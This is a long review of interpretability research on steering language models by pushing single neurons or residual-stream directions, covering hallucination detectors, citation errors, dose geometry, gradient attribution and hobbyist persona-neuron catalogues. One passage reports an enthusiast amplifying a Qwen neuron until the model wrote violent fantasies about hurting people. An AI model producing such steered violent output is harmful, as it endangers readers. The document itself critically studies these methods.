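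The error rates in the last column raise a problem for this conclusion because they differ so much between datasets. Meditron got 74% of the USMLE questions wrong but only 5% of the automatically generated ones. If the headline scores pool all four datasets, as the counts suggest, a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, this alone would achieve nearly the whole score. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested detectors within a single exam dataset, the detectors for these two models scored only 0.58 to 0.61. Those for Llama 3.1 scored 0.79 and 0.86, so its activations do contain information about individual errors.

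To test whether the activations control hallucination, Vankadaru and colleagues intervened on a held-out fifth of the questions, mainly at the layer where detection worked best. They either changed the neurons with the highest CETT scores or shifted the activations along a chosen direction. That direction was either the main axis of variation in the activations or the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. For comparison, they also tested random neurons, unrelated directions and an intervention of zero strength.

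Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096), so the selected neurons had at most a very small advantage. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering had no significant effect in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Several of these tests were unlikely to detect an effect because the held-out questions included fewer than 50 wrong answers.

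Vankadaru and colleagues also tested whether stronger interventions worked better. The log-odds of a correct answer changed by −0.0045 per unit of intervention strength, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.020. They argue that this flat response makes it unlikely that the interventions were too weak. However, the response would also be flat if all the strengths tested were too low. The shift of 0.012 suggests that the interventions rarely changed an answer.

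Across the interventions tested, a stronger detection signal did not predict a larger causal effect. This finding applies only to steering at a single layer, so changing several layers, or a larger combination of directions, might still work.

### Fabricated citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, report that suppressing selected neurons makes a model more accurate. They asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (the code that identifies a publication) against a database and web searches. They also looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that predict errors in each of these fields.

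Their selection method was designed to avoid the instability that Cavus and colleagues found. They trained a classifier on the CETT scores of all 1,769,472 MLP neurons with an elastic-net penalty, which adds the following to the prediction error:

α r Σ_j |w_j| + (α(1 − r)/2) Σ_j w_j²

Here w_j is the weight of neuron j, α sets the penalty's overall strength and r was 0.8. The first term removes most neurons, as before, while the second makes it easier for correlated neurons to remain together. Chen and colleagues repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

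They then multiplied the activations of each field's neurons by a constant while the model wrote new references. The table gives the accuracy of the field each set of neurons was meant to affect.

| Field | Neurons | Unmodified | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
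| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Zeroing the selected neurons raised accuracy noticeably for titles and authors but lowered it for years and venues. Across the five fields, accuracy rose by an average of about one percentage point. Each setting covered only about 100 references, so a difference between two settings has a standard error of roughly six points, even if every reference is treated as independent. The gains for titles and authors are barely larger than this standard error.

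Chen and colleagues rely more on the comparison with random neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons gave higher accuracy than zeroing random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). Much of this advantage arises because zeroing the random sets lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for at most 0.013% of the network's neurons. Some of the five random sets may have included neurons that matter for all text, or exact references may be unusually easy to disrupt.

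Amplification had a much clearer effect. Accuracy fell in every targeted field (p = 0.031, the lowest value this one-sided test can produce with five fields). The output was still valid JSON, the required structured format, in 99% of cases, so the model had not started producing nonsense. That rate was 100% both without intervention and with the selected neurons zeroed, and 97% with random neurons zeroed.

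But a perfectly formatted reference can still be wrong in every field. Amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy from 17.5% to zero and DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4%, which looks like a general loss of recall. Amplifying the DOI neurons had a more specific effect, lowering DOI accuracy by 16.5 points while accuracy in the other four fields rose. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on which neurons are amplified.

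### Changing the probe without changing the answer

*Psychological Concept Neurons* shows more closely where control fails, because it measures how similar interventions affect both a probe and the model's answer. The main model, Llama 3 8B, received 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and had to name which of five traits each described. For each trait, the paper selects the 30% of MLP neurons that best distinguish it from the others, a far larger share than in the hallucination studies. The intervention raises the activations of the neurons for a target trait and lowers those of the neurons for the correct trait.

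When the experimenters did this at layer 16, the prediction of a probe trained on that layer often switched to the target trait, with success rates above 80% for some traits. The model's answers were harder to change. When the experimenters included neurons from every layer, the answer switched to the target in at most about half of cases, and attempts to induce Agreeableness or Negative Emotionality often produced "Extraversion" instead. When they changed only neurons in layer 16, the answer almost never switched to the target.

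This is less surprising because the probe scores each trait by a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates. Changes to neurons in the same layer therefore add up directly in the score, as they do in a word's logit along the direct path. But the answer also depends on all the later layers, which may not respond to the change or may offset it, so a shift in the probe's score shows only that the intervention reached the residual stream.

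Directions in the residual stream can also detect a property well but have little effect on the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions in three models. For truthfulness, the best detectors, with an AUROC of about 0.96, had only weak effects on the answer, and the directions with the strongest effects were somewhat worse detectors. For sentiment, the directions with the strongest effects also detected it well, though not best. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports on seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, including one trained with a reward. None consistently changed the model's success on new questions, but the evaluations were small.

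### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Most of the medical questions offer a fixed set of options, and a model that doesn't know which drug treats a condition can't answer correctly just by guessing less. Suppressing neurons that promote guessing might therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if those neurons work as Gao and colleagues describe. Their tests gave the model a better alternative to guessing, such as rejecting a false premise. But the difference in tasks can't fully explain the medical result, because stronger interventions didn't reliably lower accuracy either.

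An intervention can also disturb some measures more easily than others. Suppose an intervention leaves each token correct 90% of the time, independently of the others. A one-token exam answer is then right 90% of the time, but a ten-token title is completely right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A modest general disturbance could therefore look like strong control over citations and have little effect on a medical exam.

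The effects of the number of neurons and the choice of layers are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues changed neurons throughout the network, while Vankadaru and colleagues worked mainly at one layer. In the personality experiment, including all layers gave much more control over the answer, but it also meant changing many more neurons. The number of neurons doesn't explain the results by itself, since changing 30% of the neurons still gave only partial control, while changing the 30 DOI neurons had one of the more specific effects.

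Intervening at the layer where the probe worked best may also have been a poor choice. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tests whether the best layer for probing is also the best for steering in speech models. In Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, a probe for the speaker's sex worked best at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23, and probe performance and steering benefit were essentially uncorrelated across layers. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, probing worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. The medical neurons might have more influence at another layer, but there is no direct evidence of this.

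Differences in controls probably explain much of the rest. The largest reported effects come from amplifying the H-Neurons and the citation neurons, but neither effect was compared with that of amplifying a matched random set of neurons by the same amount. In the medical study, which has random controls, the selected neurons have little more effect than random ones. In the study by Cavus and colleagues, which also has them, suppressing the selected neurons slightly lowers accuracy. The citation study is the only one in which suppression seems to make a model more factual, and its gains are uncertain and limited to two fields.

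A fairer comparison would scale the medical neurons in every layer, scale random neurons by the same factors, and let the model decline to answer. If the selected neurons control hallucination, suppressing them should turn wrong answers into refusals without changing correct answers.

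## How hard a neuron can be pushed before the text breaks down

An intervention on a neuron may have no effect because it is too weak, or ruin the text because it is too strong. The flat response in the medical study, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how large the interventions were relative to the network's own activity. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) proposes a scale for the strength of a single-neuron intervention and uses it to predict whether a neuron can change a model's behaviour before the text breaks down.

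### From addition to multiplication, and from English to Chinese

Liu's cleanest example is an MLP neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Given "3+4=", the model normally adds. When Liu added a large enough multiple of the neuron's write direction to the residual stream, the model wrote "3 × 4 = 12" instead. It gave the correct product for other pairs of numbers too, so the neuron doesn't just promote one answer. The model also switched to multiplication when the prompt contained worked examples of addition.

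However, the switch took about eight tokens to appear. No prompt switched within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 doses, and larger doses did not speed it up. Perhaps the neuron only makes the multiplication sign more likely, and the model then completes "3 × 4 =" as it would if a person had typed it. Liu also compared the probabilities of the product and the sum as answers without letting the model generate text first. Pushing the neuron cut the sum's lead in log-probability from 3.5 to about 0.4 but never made the product more likely than the sum. This suggests that the switch depends partly on what the model has already written, though the comparison is biased against products because they tend to be longer.

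The other example is a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. Pushing it made the model answer English questions in Chinese on all 12 prompts, including "What is a computer?". The answers were fluent and on topic. The model switched to Chinese even when it was told to answer in English, whereas clamping thousands of language-specific units had usually failed under that instruction.

For each of the two neurons, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer by the same relative amount. None of the random neurons switched the operation or the language, and the model kept adding correctly or writing fluent English. This is good evidence that the effects are specific to the two selected neurons, although each test used few prompts.

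Once a reply has started in Chinese, though, the model usually continues in Chinese even if the neuron is no longer pushed. After Liu stopped pushing it, the text stayed in Chinese in at least 83% of cases. The unmodified model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when given the Chinese opening, and on none when given its usual English opening. Pushing the neuron may therefore only have to change the first few words.

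In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) built a direction from the output vectors of five common Chinese characters and five common English words. Adding it to the residual stream at each step switched the output to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, but this worked in only 3 of the 19 models they tested.

Liu found no such neuron for some other behaviours. In one case, Liu searched 57,344 neurons in Llama for one that would make it answer in JSON instead of prose. Many raised the probability of the opening brace, and one produced a brace on half its prompts. But even the best neuron produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. These neurons affect the opening brace without controlling whether the answer is in JSON.

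### The geometry of a push

Let r be the residual stream vector at the neuron's layer and v the neuron's write direction. A dose of t changes r to r + t·v, so the length of the push is t‖v‖. Liu defines the neuron's budget as

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

which is the dose at which the push is as long as the residual stream vector itself. The length of v comes from the model's weights, and a single run on ordinary text gives a typical length for r. The relative dose, or coupling, is then

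g = t / B = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

Each later block rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so only the direction of the residual stream vector affects what the block computes. Liu measures the change in direction by the alignment cos θ, where θ is the angle between r + t·v and v.

Before the push, r and v are nearly at right angles for most neurons, as unrelated vectors usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions. The vectors r and t·v then form the two shorter sides of a right triangle whose longest side is r + t·v. By Pythagoras' theorem,

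cos θ = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

A push as long as the residual stream vector r (g = 1) gives an alignment of 0.71. Doubling the push raises the alignment only to 0.89, because the alignment can approach 1 but never reach it. Rearranging the formula gives g = cos θ / √(1 − cos² θ), so an alignment of 0.3 needs a push 0.3/√0.91 ≈ 0.31 times as long as r.

Liu's measurements in six models match the formula to two decimal places, but this confirms only the geometry, not any effect on behaviour. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) provides an independent check. If the original vector, the push and the resulting vector form a right triangle, the result's length relative to the original, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, equals 1. Pushing along one learned feature gave a relative length of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.86 at one dose, and 1.58 and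 0.65 at twice that dose, so the products are 1.01 and 1.03. Pushing three features together at the larger dose gave a product of 1.15, so the right triangle describes combined pushes less accurately.

### Comparing doses between experiments

The raw change in a neuron's activation can be a misleading measure of how hard the neuron is pushed. In a small Qwen model studied in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), one neuron's write direction has a length of 0.606, while a steering vector has a length of 189. The neuron's activation would have to change by 312 to produce a push of the same length.

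Some recent experiments state the strength of a push relative to the residual stream. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers continuations of Joseph Conrad's novel between calm and storm, tests pushes from 5% to 50% of the residual stream's average length at each layer. Making a calm passage stormy was easier than making a stormy one calm, so the strength required also depends on the starting text.

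A relative dose can also rule out an explanation of a failure. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a fixed set of steering coefficients destroyed coherence at layer 24 of a model with two billion parameters, and attributes this to a push about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22. But the residual stream vector was also about 2.5 times as long at layer 24. If the push grew only in proportion to that length, the relative dose was the same at both layers, so the stronger push does not explain the collapse.

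### The room between a change and a collapse

Liu calls the alignment at which a behaviour changes the trigger, and the alignment at which the text collapses the ceiling. A neuron can change the behaviour and keep the text coherent only if the trigger is below the ceiling. For the arithmetic neuron, the behaviour begins to change at about 0.3, and the ceiling is about 0.84. The language neuron has a trigger of 0.32 and a similar ceiling.

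Small pushes may do nothing because the network corrects for them. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's residual stream vector to another's and found that the output barely changed within certain regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies the same resistance by rotating the vector without changing its length, which isolates the change in direction that matters in Liu's account.

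The measured trigger also depends on how much text the model writes. The language neuron had no effect below an alignment of about 0.18. At 0.20 the switch typically took 96 tokens, and at 0.28 it came with the first token. A test that stopped after ten tokens would have overestimated the trigger.

Very large pushes fail for a simple mathematical reason, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, set out. Write N for the rescaling step. Multiplying its input by a positive constant changes nothing, so

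N(r + t·v) = N(r/t + v)

As t grows, r/t shrinks to zero and only N(v) remains. The prompt affects the output only through r, so when the experimenter pushes at every position, the model eventually predicts the same next token whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that this limit also holds after all the later layers. At an extreme strength, a steering vector for joy put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most probable tokens. A direction that changes the content of a text at moderate strength can therefore produce little more than the words it promotes when pushed much harder.

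They also show, in a simplified model, that any steering makes predictions worse on average, and that at small strengths the harm is proportional to the square of the strength. The real models they tested followed the same pattern at small strengths. There is therefore no reason to expect a range of strengths without side effects, though the side effects may be negligible if the strength is small enough.

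Liu pushed random neurons in eight models to find where text collapses in practice. The table gives the average relative dose at collapse and the alignment calculated from it. The participation ratio is roughly the number of coordinates that account for most of the length of r.

| Model | Participation ratio | g at collapse | Alignment at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
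| Qwen3.5-2B | 27.5 | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.7 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 184 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.4 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In Llama, when a behaviour changes at a g of 0.31, the text typically collapses only at more than four times that dose. In Gemma 3, the text collapses at about the same dose that would change the behaviour, which leaves almost no room for control.

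Liu explains Gemma's fragility by its participation ratio of 1.1, which means that one coordinate accounts for nearly all the length of r. If the ratio is defined in the usual way, that coordinate makes up about 95% of the squared length, and the others together have a length of about 0.22‖r‖. A push of 0.31‖r‖ is then about 1.4 times as long as the rest of the vector, which is close to the value at which the other models collapse. The match is rough, because rounding in the published ratio alone could put the 1.4 anywhere from 1.2 to 2.0. But it suggests that Gemma looks fragile mainly because one huge coordinate inflates ‖r‖, the length against which the push is measured.

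Gemma 3 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how far a single neuron's activation can move the stream. Clamping a neuron in Gemma 3 is therefore not equivalent to adding its write direction directly to the residual stream, although the two are equivalent in Llama and Qwen.

### Testing the rule on new neurons

Liu's rule is nearly true by definition. Coherent control means that the behaviour has changed and the text has not collapsed, so it can only occur between the trigger and the ceiling. Liu acknowledges this but argues that the rule still makes predictions, because one can estimate both limits before intervening. The estimated ceiling depends on the neuron's budget and a constant for the model family, adjusted for depth. But the estimated trigger is only a typical value for the kind of behaviour, and attempts to predict it from the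 network itself failed.

Liu tested the rule by recording predictions for 15 new neurons in five models before measuring them. All 15 were candidates for controlling whether a model refuses a request, so the test didn't cover arithmetic or language.

The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). The yes-or-no predictions of whether a neuron could exert coherent control were right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Predicting "yes" every time would have been right for 10. A forecaster with a two-in-three chance of being right about each neuron would get at least 11 right about 40% of the time, so the yes-or-no predictions are very weak evidence. Liu puts more weight on the predicted ceilings.

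The published results for each neuron show that, outside Gemma 3, Liu's predictions were no more accurate than simpler ones. The only two neurons that Liu correctly predicted would fail are in Gemma 3, whose ceiling is unusually low. In the other four models, Liu's verdicts were right for 9 of 13 neurons, while predicting "yes" every time would have been right for 10. Predicting a ceiling of 0.83 for every neuron in those models would have given an average error of 0.14, the same as Liu's individual predictions. That a single constant works this well supports measuring a push relative to the residual stream, because 0.83 is an alignment and has no meaning in raw activations. But the test provides no evidence that the finer predictions for particular neurons work.

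Errors also look smaller when expressed as alignments than as doses. Among the random neurons in Llama, the standard deviation of the relative dose at collapse was 29% of the average. A dose one standard deviation above the average (about 1.88) is 81% larger than one a standard deviation below it (about 1.04), but the corresponding alignments are 0.88 and 0.72. An experimenter who chooses a dose from the predicted ceiling could therefore miss by a much larger proportion than an alignment error of 0.14 would seem to imply.

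Liu also specified in advance what would refute the rule, including a collapse far below the predicted ceiling. One neuron near the output collapsed at an alignment of 0.27 instead of the predicted 0.74. Liu does not count this as a refutation, because the neuron didn't change the behaviour at any dose that left the text coherent, and the plan had placed such neurons in a separate category. A late neuron may well have too few layers after it to affect the behaviour, but this exception makes the rule much harder to refute.

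### Broken text that still looks fluent

These ceilings depend on how Liu detects collapse. The main measure is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. The text "great great great great great" has four pairs, all the same, so it scores 0.25, below Liu's limit of 0.30. For Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, the measure is the number of different characters divided by the total number of characters.

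Counting repeated word pairs catches repetition but misses fluent nonsense, such as a well-written paragraph on the wrong subject. Liu describes such outputs at high doses, where the text drifted into templates and filler. Liu also warns that the measure can wrongly flag long, fluent texts. The arithmetic neuron experiment avoids the problem by checking for the exact product. The problem remains for the language neuron because, near its ceiling, the model still produces Chinese characters after the answer has become repetitive.

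*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a similar failure. Pushing three features in the negative direction at the same time turned the output into placeholder text for every kind of prompt, but an automatic check for degenerate patterns flagged only 4.2% of the samples. A measure based on the probability of the text showed the change much more clearly, rising to 4.4 times its unsteered value.

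Accuracy can suffer long before the text becomes repetitive. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* found that, in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that kept accuracy on multiplication problems within five percentage points of its original level was 1% of the residual stream's length. In Liu's experiments, text from Qwen2.5-3B collapsed at an average push of 162%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and directions, but the gap is large. Even if a neuron has a wide window between trigger and ceiling, pushing it could damage the model's other abilities throughout that window, and Liu doesn't claim otherwise.

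Some experimenters set a stricter limit on steering strength. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical size of the activations and uses the largest at which no more than 10% of the output is incoherent. Such limits matter because average coherence can fall steeply. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting across five categories of behaviour. A 10% limit does not prevent damage that the coherence score doesn't measure.

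### Why gradients can miss a controlling neuron

Pushing every neuron at several doses would take far too long, so researchers often use gradients to decide which ones to test. The gradient is the slope of the output score at the neuron's normal activation. Let M(a) be the lead of Chinese over English in the model's next-word scores when the activation is a. A shift of δ changes it to

M(a + δ) = M(a) + M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + …

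Ranking neurons by gradient uses only the slope M′(a). Suppose the lead starts at −1, the slope is zero and M″(a) is 2. A shift of 0.1 raises the lead only to −0.99, but a shift of 1.5 raises it to 1.25, which changes the language. The ranking would still put this neuron last because its slope is zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that the squared term accounts for most of the error in using gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation.

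Both of Liu's example neurons have very low gradients. The language neuron is in the bottom few percent, and the arithmetic neuron ranks last in a pool of 61. Liu attributes this to the neurons' write directions, which don't directly favour the new output and take effect only through later layers. But Liu also describes the arithmetic neuron as writing directly toward the output that distinguishes the two operations, which is inconsistent with this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the gradient measures the effect on the next token, while the switch to multiplication appears about eight tokens later.

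Ranking neurons by M″ instead doesn't solve the problem. Liu tried this with 200 neurons in two Qwen models, and those with the highest values had no effect on the arithmetic.

Liu also argues that neurons with high gradients are especially likely to make the text collapse. A longer write direction tends to raise the gradient and reduces the budget, so the neuron reaches its ceiling at a smaller dose. But by Liu's own geometry, the neuron also reaches its trigger at a proportionally smaller dose. So a longer write direction makes collapse more likely only when experimenters give every neuron the same raw dose.

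Gradients also give poor estimates for components other than neurons. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that, for connections between components, gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradients miss many components because of how attention works. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, a tiny change has almost no effect, but a large one can shift that weight to another position.

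The problem with local gradients varies by task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods by how well the attention heads and MLP blocks they select reproduce the model's performance. On four arithmetic tasks, multiplying each activation by its gradient scored 0.14, while integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, scored between 0.91 and 1.20. On subject–verb agreement, the two methods were almost equal. A poor result from a local gradient is therefore no reason to reject integrated gradients, and Liu does not claim that it is. The better method also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found that gradient rankings outperformed their own method on Llama.

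An older study seems to suggest that gradients should work well for most neurons. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) shifted the activations of random neurons and measured the probability of the correct one-word answer to factual questions. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In six of seven models, 92% to 97% of neurons were linear, compared with 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The relationship weakened with larger shifts.

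This standard allows considerable curvature. If the probability grew exponentially by a factor of nearly 13 across the range, the correlation would still be about 0.95. Nearly any smooth curve also looks straight over a short enough range, so the result is compatible with a sudden change at a much larger dose. Zhao and colleagues also chose neurons at random, and neurons that can switch a model's language or arithmetic are probably rare. Because they report shifts as raw activations, readers cannot tell how much of a neuron's budget a shift of 2 would use.

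## Single neurons that change a chatbot's persona, stance or advice

In autumn 2026, enthusiasts changed the activations of single neurons in Alibaba's open Qwen models and shared the results online. Some neurons supposedly made a chatbot sleepy, obsessive or cruel. These are larger claims than saying that a neuron switches a chatbot from English to Chinese, because a character or an opinion should show in answers to many unrelated questions. The evidence ranges from one social media post to a controlled experiment on the shares of 427 companies.

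### Viral neurons and catalogues

The Vietnamese news site VTC News reported that an X user, @chiefofautism, raised the activation of neuron 3838 in layer 34 of a model identified as Qwen3.8 27B. The model then wrote passages expressing a wish to hurt people, including one about watching a victim's face contort while burning. With a smaller increase, it described people in cages with chains around their necks, facing a slow death.

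The theme stayed the same when the strength of the intervention changed, which is some evidence for the claim. But VTC News does not give the prompt, the number of violent replies or any results for other neurons, and it reports that nobody has independently confirmed the experiment.

Nothing in the experiment supports the idea, raised by one commenter, that this was the "honesty" neuron and that pushing it revealed what the model secretly wanted. The model might never activate the neuron so strongly by itself, and a neuron that only promotes words for pain and fire could be enough to start a horror story.

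Other enthusiasts built tools for finding and sharing such neurons. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) describe two of these tools in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. One is neuron-explorer, a program by a developer called Lyra, and the other is Neuronary, an online catalogue of neurons with names such as "Sleepy" and "Secret obsession". Both use additive steering, scaled to the size of the residual stream.

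In late October 2026, N. Watson published two audits of these experiments and M. Bowling published one. Chawla and Dhiman summarise the audits as finding that many of the published recipes are fragile or not specific, and that their effects vary with the dose, the test setting, and quantization. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes each weight slightly. If these small changes remove a persona, the push was probably close to the smallest one that works. Watson also observed in one of the audits that the effect of pushing a neuron need not match any single label.

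Chawla and Dhiman tried four neurons from Neuronary themselves, in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. They wanted a chat character who is guarded but sometimes warm, and none of the four produced it:

| Catalogue name | Effect on the character's replies |
|---|---|
| Partner | Words such as "partner" appeared, without the intended attitude |
| Sleepy | Content about sleep appeared |
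| Second Guesser | The model echoed the prompt or dropped the character |
| Secret obsession | Repetitive, incoherent text |

This is a failure to produce a guarded character, but nothing in the catalogue had suggested one would appear. The "Sleepy" neuron arguably did what its name suggests. "Partner" is the most informative case because it looks like a pure surface statistic. "Secret obsession" may have produced incoherent output simply because the push was too strong. Chawla and Dhiman tested the four neurons at one dose, and they warn that the same dose value does not give the same push in different tools, because each tool measures the residual stream on a different passage.

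### What to expect when every neuron is tried

A striking reply from one neuron is less surprising when somebody has searched through hundreds of thousands of them. One public project published its whole search of a chat model with 442,368 MLP neurons. The experimenters pushed each neuron alone, up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. About one in eleven of the 884,736 replies was odd. In 34,220 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 (4.0%) were off-topic, and 8,827 presented an AI assistant that had changed in a notably weird way.

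Between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons must therefore have produced a persona when pushed in at least one direction, depending on how many did so in both. That many neurons could easily supply a catalogue of a few dozen entertaining personas, even if most gave dull or unstable results. The 3.9% would overstate the effect of the pushes if the unmodified model also occasionally claimed to be a person.

Asking a chatbot "Who are you?" makes it easy for a single neuron to produce a persona. The reply usually begins with "I am" and a noun, so the neuron only has to promote the word "sailor" at that position, and the model will then fill in details such as a ship and a home port. A persona in the fuller sense would also affect answers to unrelated questions, such as one about tax law.

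Some striking replies will occur simply because pushing any neuron disturbs the model. Suppose each push has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a striking reply for reasons unrelated to the neuron. A full search in both directions would then produce about 88 such replies. If the experimenter repeated those 88 pushes with a new question, and the chance was the same and independent, the expected number of striking replies would be 0.009. Repeating the push on new questions therefore removes most chance results, while showing more of the original reply removes none.

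The same base rate limits what a matched random control can establish. If 3.9% of pushes produce a persona, ten randomly chosen pushes will produce none about 67% of the time, and three will produce none about 89% of the time. An experimenter would usually see a clean contrast between the chosen neuron and the random ones, even though thousands of other neurons would have worked as well. If none of ten random neurons has the effect, up to 26% of all neurons could still have it at the 95% confidence level. For three random neurons, the limit is 63%. Such controls show that not every push causes the effect, but they are weak evidence of how rare it is.

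Searches like this are becoming easier. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for inspecting model internals, announced in November 2026 that its collection covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models. As people search more neurons, the best example they find will be more impressive, so later findings need stricter tests than earlier ones to be as convincing.

### A distant character in Qwen3.5-4B

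After the catalogue neurons failed, Chawla and Dhiman searched for a neuron themselves. Their target was a "distant crush", a fictional adult who texts a friend, sometimes warmly and sometimes with reserve. They call this a social stance, meaning whether a reply welcomes an invitation, shows eagerness or keeps the other person at a distance.

They wrote two replies to each of eight messages, one guarded and one eager. To "Can we meet again soon?", for example, the guarded reply is "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see." They ran all 16 replies through the model and averaged each neuron's activation over the words of each reply. Let ā^g and ā^e be a neuron's averages for the guarded and eager replies to one message, v its write direction, and m the median length of the residual stream vector after that layer. The neuron's score is

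q = (‖v‖ / m) × mean over the eight messages of (ā^g − ā^e)

The factor ‖v‖/m converts the difference in activation into a relative dose. A neuron scores highly if, on its own, it moves the residual stream much further for guarded replies than for eager ones, or vice versa.

Eight pairs are very few for choosing among 294,912 neurons. If the scores differed only by chance and followed a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average. All eight eager replies also contain an exclamation mark, while none of the guarded replies do, so a neuron that tracks exclamation marks would score as well as one that tracks emotional distance. Chawla and Dhiman use the ranking only to find candidates, then judge each one by what the model writes when they push it.

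In earlier rounds of the search, the eager replies were in the style of an AI assistant, and the neurons selected either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. Once both sides of the comparison used the character's own voice, the search led to neuron 7515 in layer 9. Pushing it at a relative dose of 0.6 produced coherent, cold refusals for every random seed, and pushing it the other way produced effusive warmth. At 0.3, the character declined an invitation but proposed an alternative, which was closer to the intended attitude.

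For the final test, they wrote eight new social messages and one arithmetic question, and generated three replies to each. The prompt specified the character's name, age and reply length but no personality. Three language models from different companies rated each reply from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back). They were not told which intervention had produced it. The table gives the average ratings. The ranges cover three random neurons from the same layer.

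| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Neuron 7515 clearly has a larger effect than the random neurons, but every random neuron also made the character more distant on average, in one case by almost half as much. This is partly because the unmodified character is already rated close to the scale's minimum of 1, so almost any disturbance that changes the ratings raises them. Neuron 7515 adds one and a half to two points compared with the unmodified model, but roughly one point compared with the strongest random neuron.

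The three raters are also weaker evidence than three repetitions of the experiment would be, because they judged the same replies. Raters B and C agreed exactly on 256 of 324 outputs. One human reviewer compared replies from neuron 7515 with replies from a random neuron. The reviewer found many of the pairs about the same, but judged the reply from neuron 7515 more distant when there was a noticeable difference. The change moved the model ratings by more than a point on average, but it was evidently often too small for a person to notice.

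#### Changing the tone between messages

The study's most useful evidence on content comes from six-turn conversations in which the direction of the push changed between replies. The model's earlier replies stayed in the conversation, so after giving a cold reply, the model had to continue from it.

The average distance was between 3.05 and 3.43 at the positive setting, depending on the rater, and between 1.39 and 1.55 at the negative setting, about the same as without any push. Across 24 planned changes of mood, the raters judged that the replies moved in the planned direction 21, 19 and 18 times, and in the opposite direction once or twice. With a random neuron on the same schedule, the replies moved as planned 7 to 9 times and the opposite way 7 to 12 times.

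The character became warm again after the push ended, although its own cold messages were still in the conversation. This is hard to explain if the model was only continuing a cold opening. By contrast, once the language neuron had started a reply in Chinese, the text usually stayed in Chinese after the push ended. The neuron that made the character cold must therefore affect each reply separately. It may still do so only through the reply's first words, because a text message that begins with "Maybe" rarely goes on to express delight. Pushing the neuron only after the first few words of a reply would test this.

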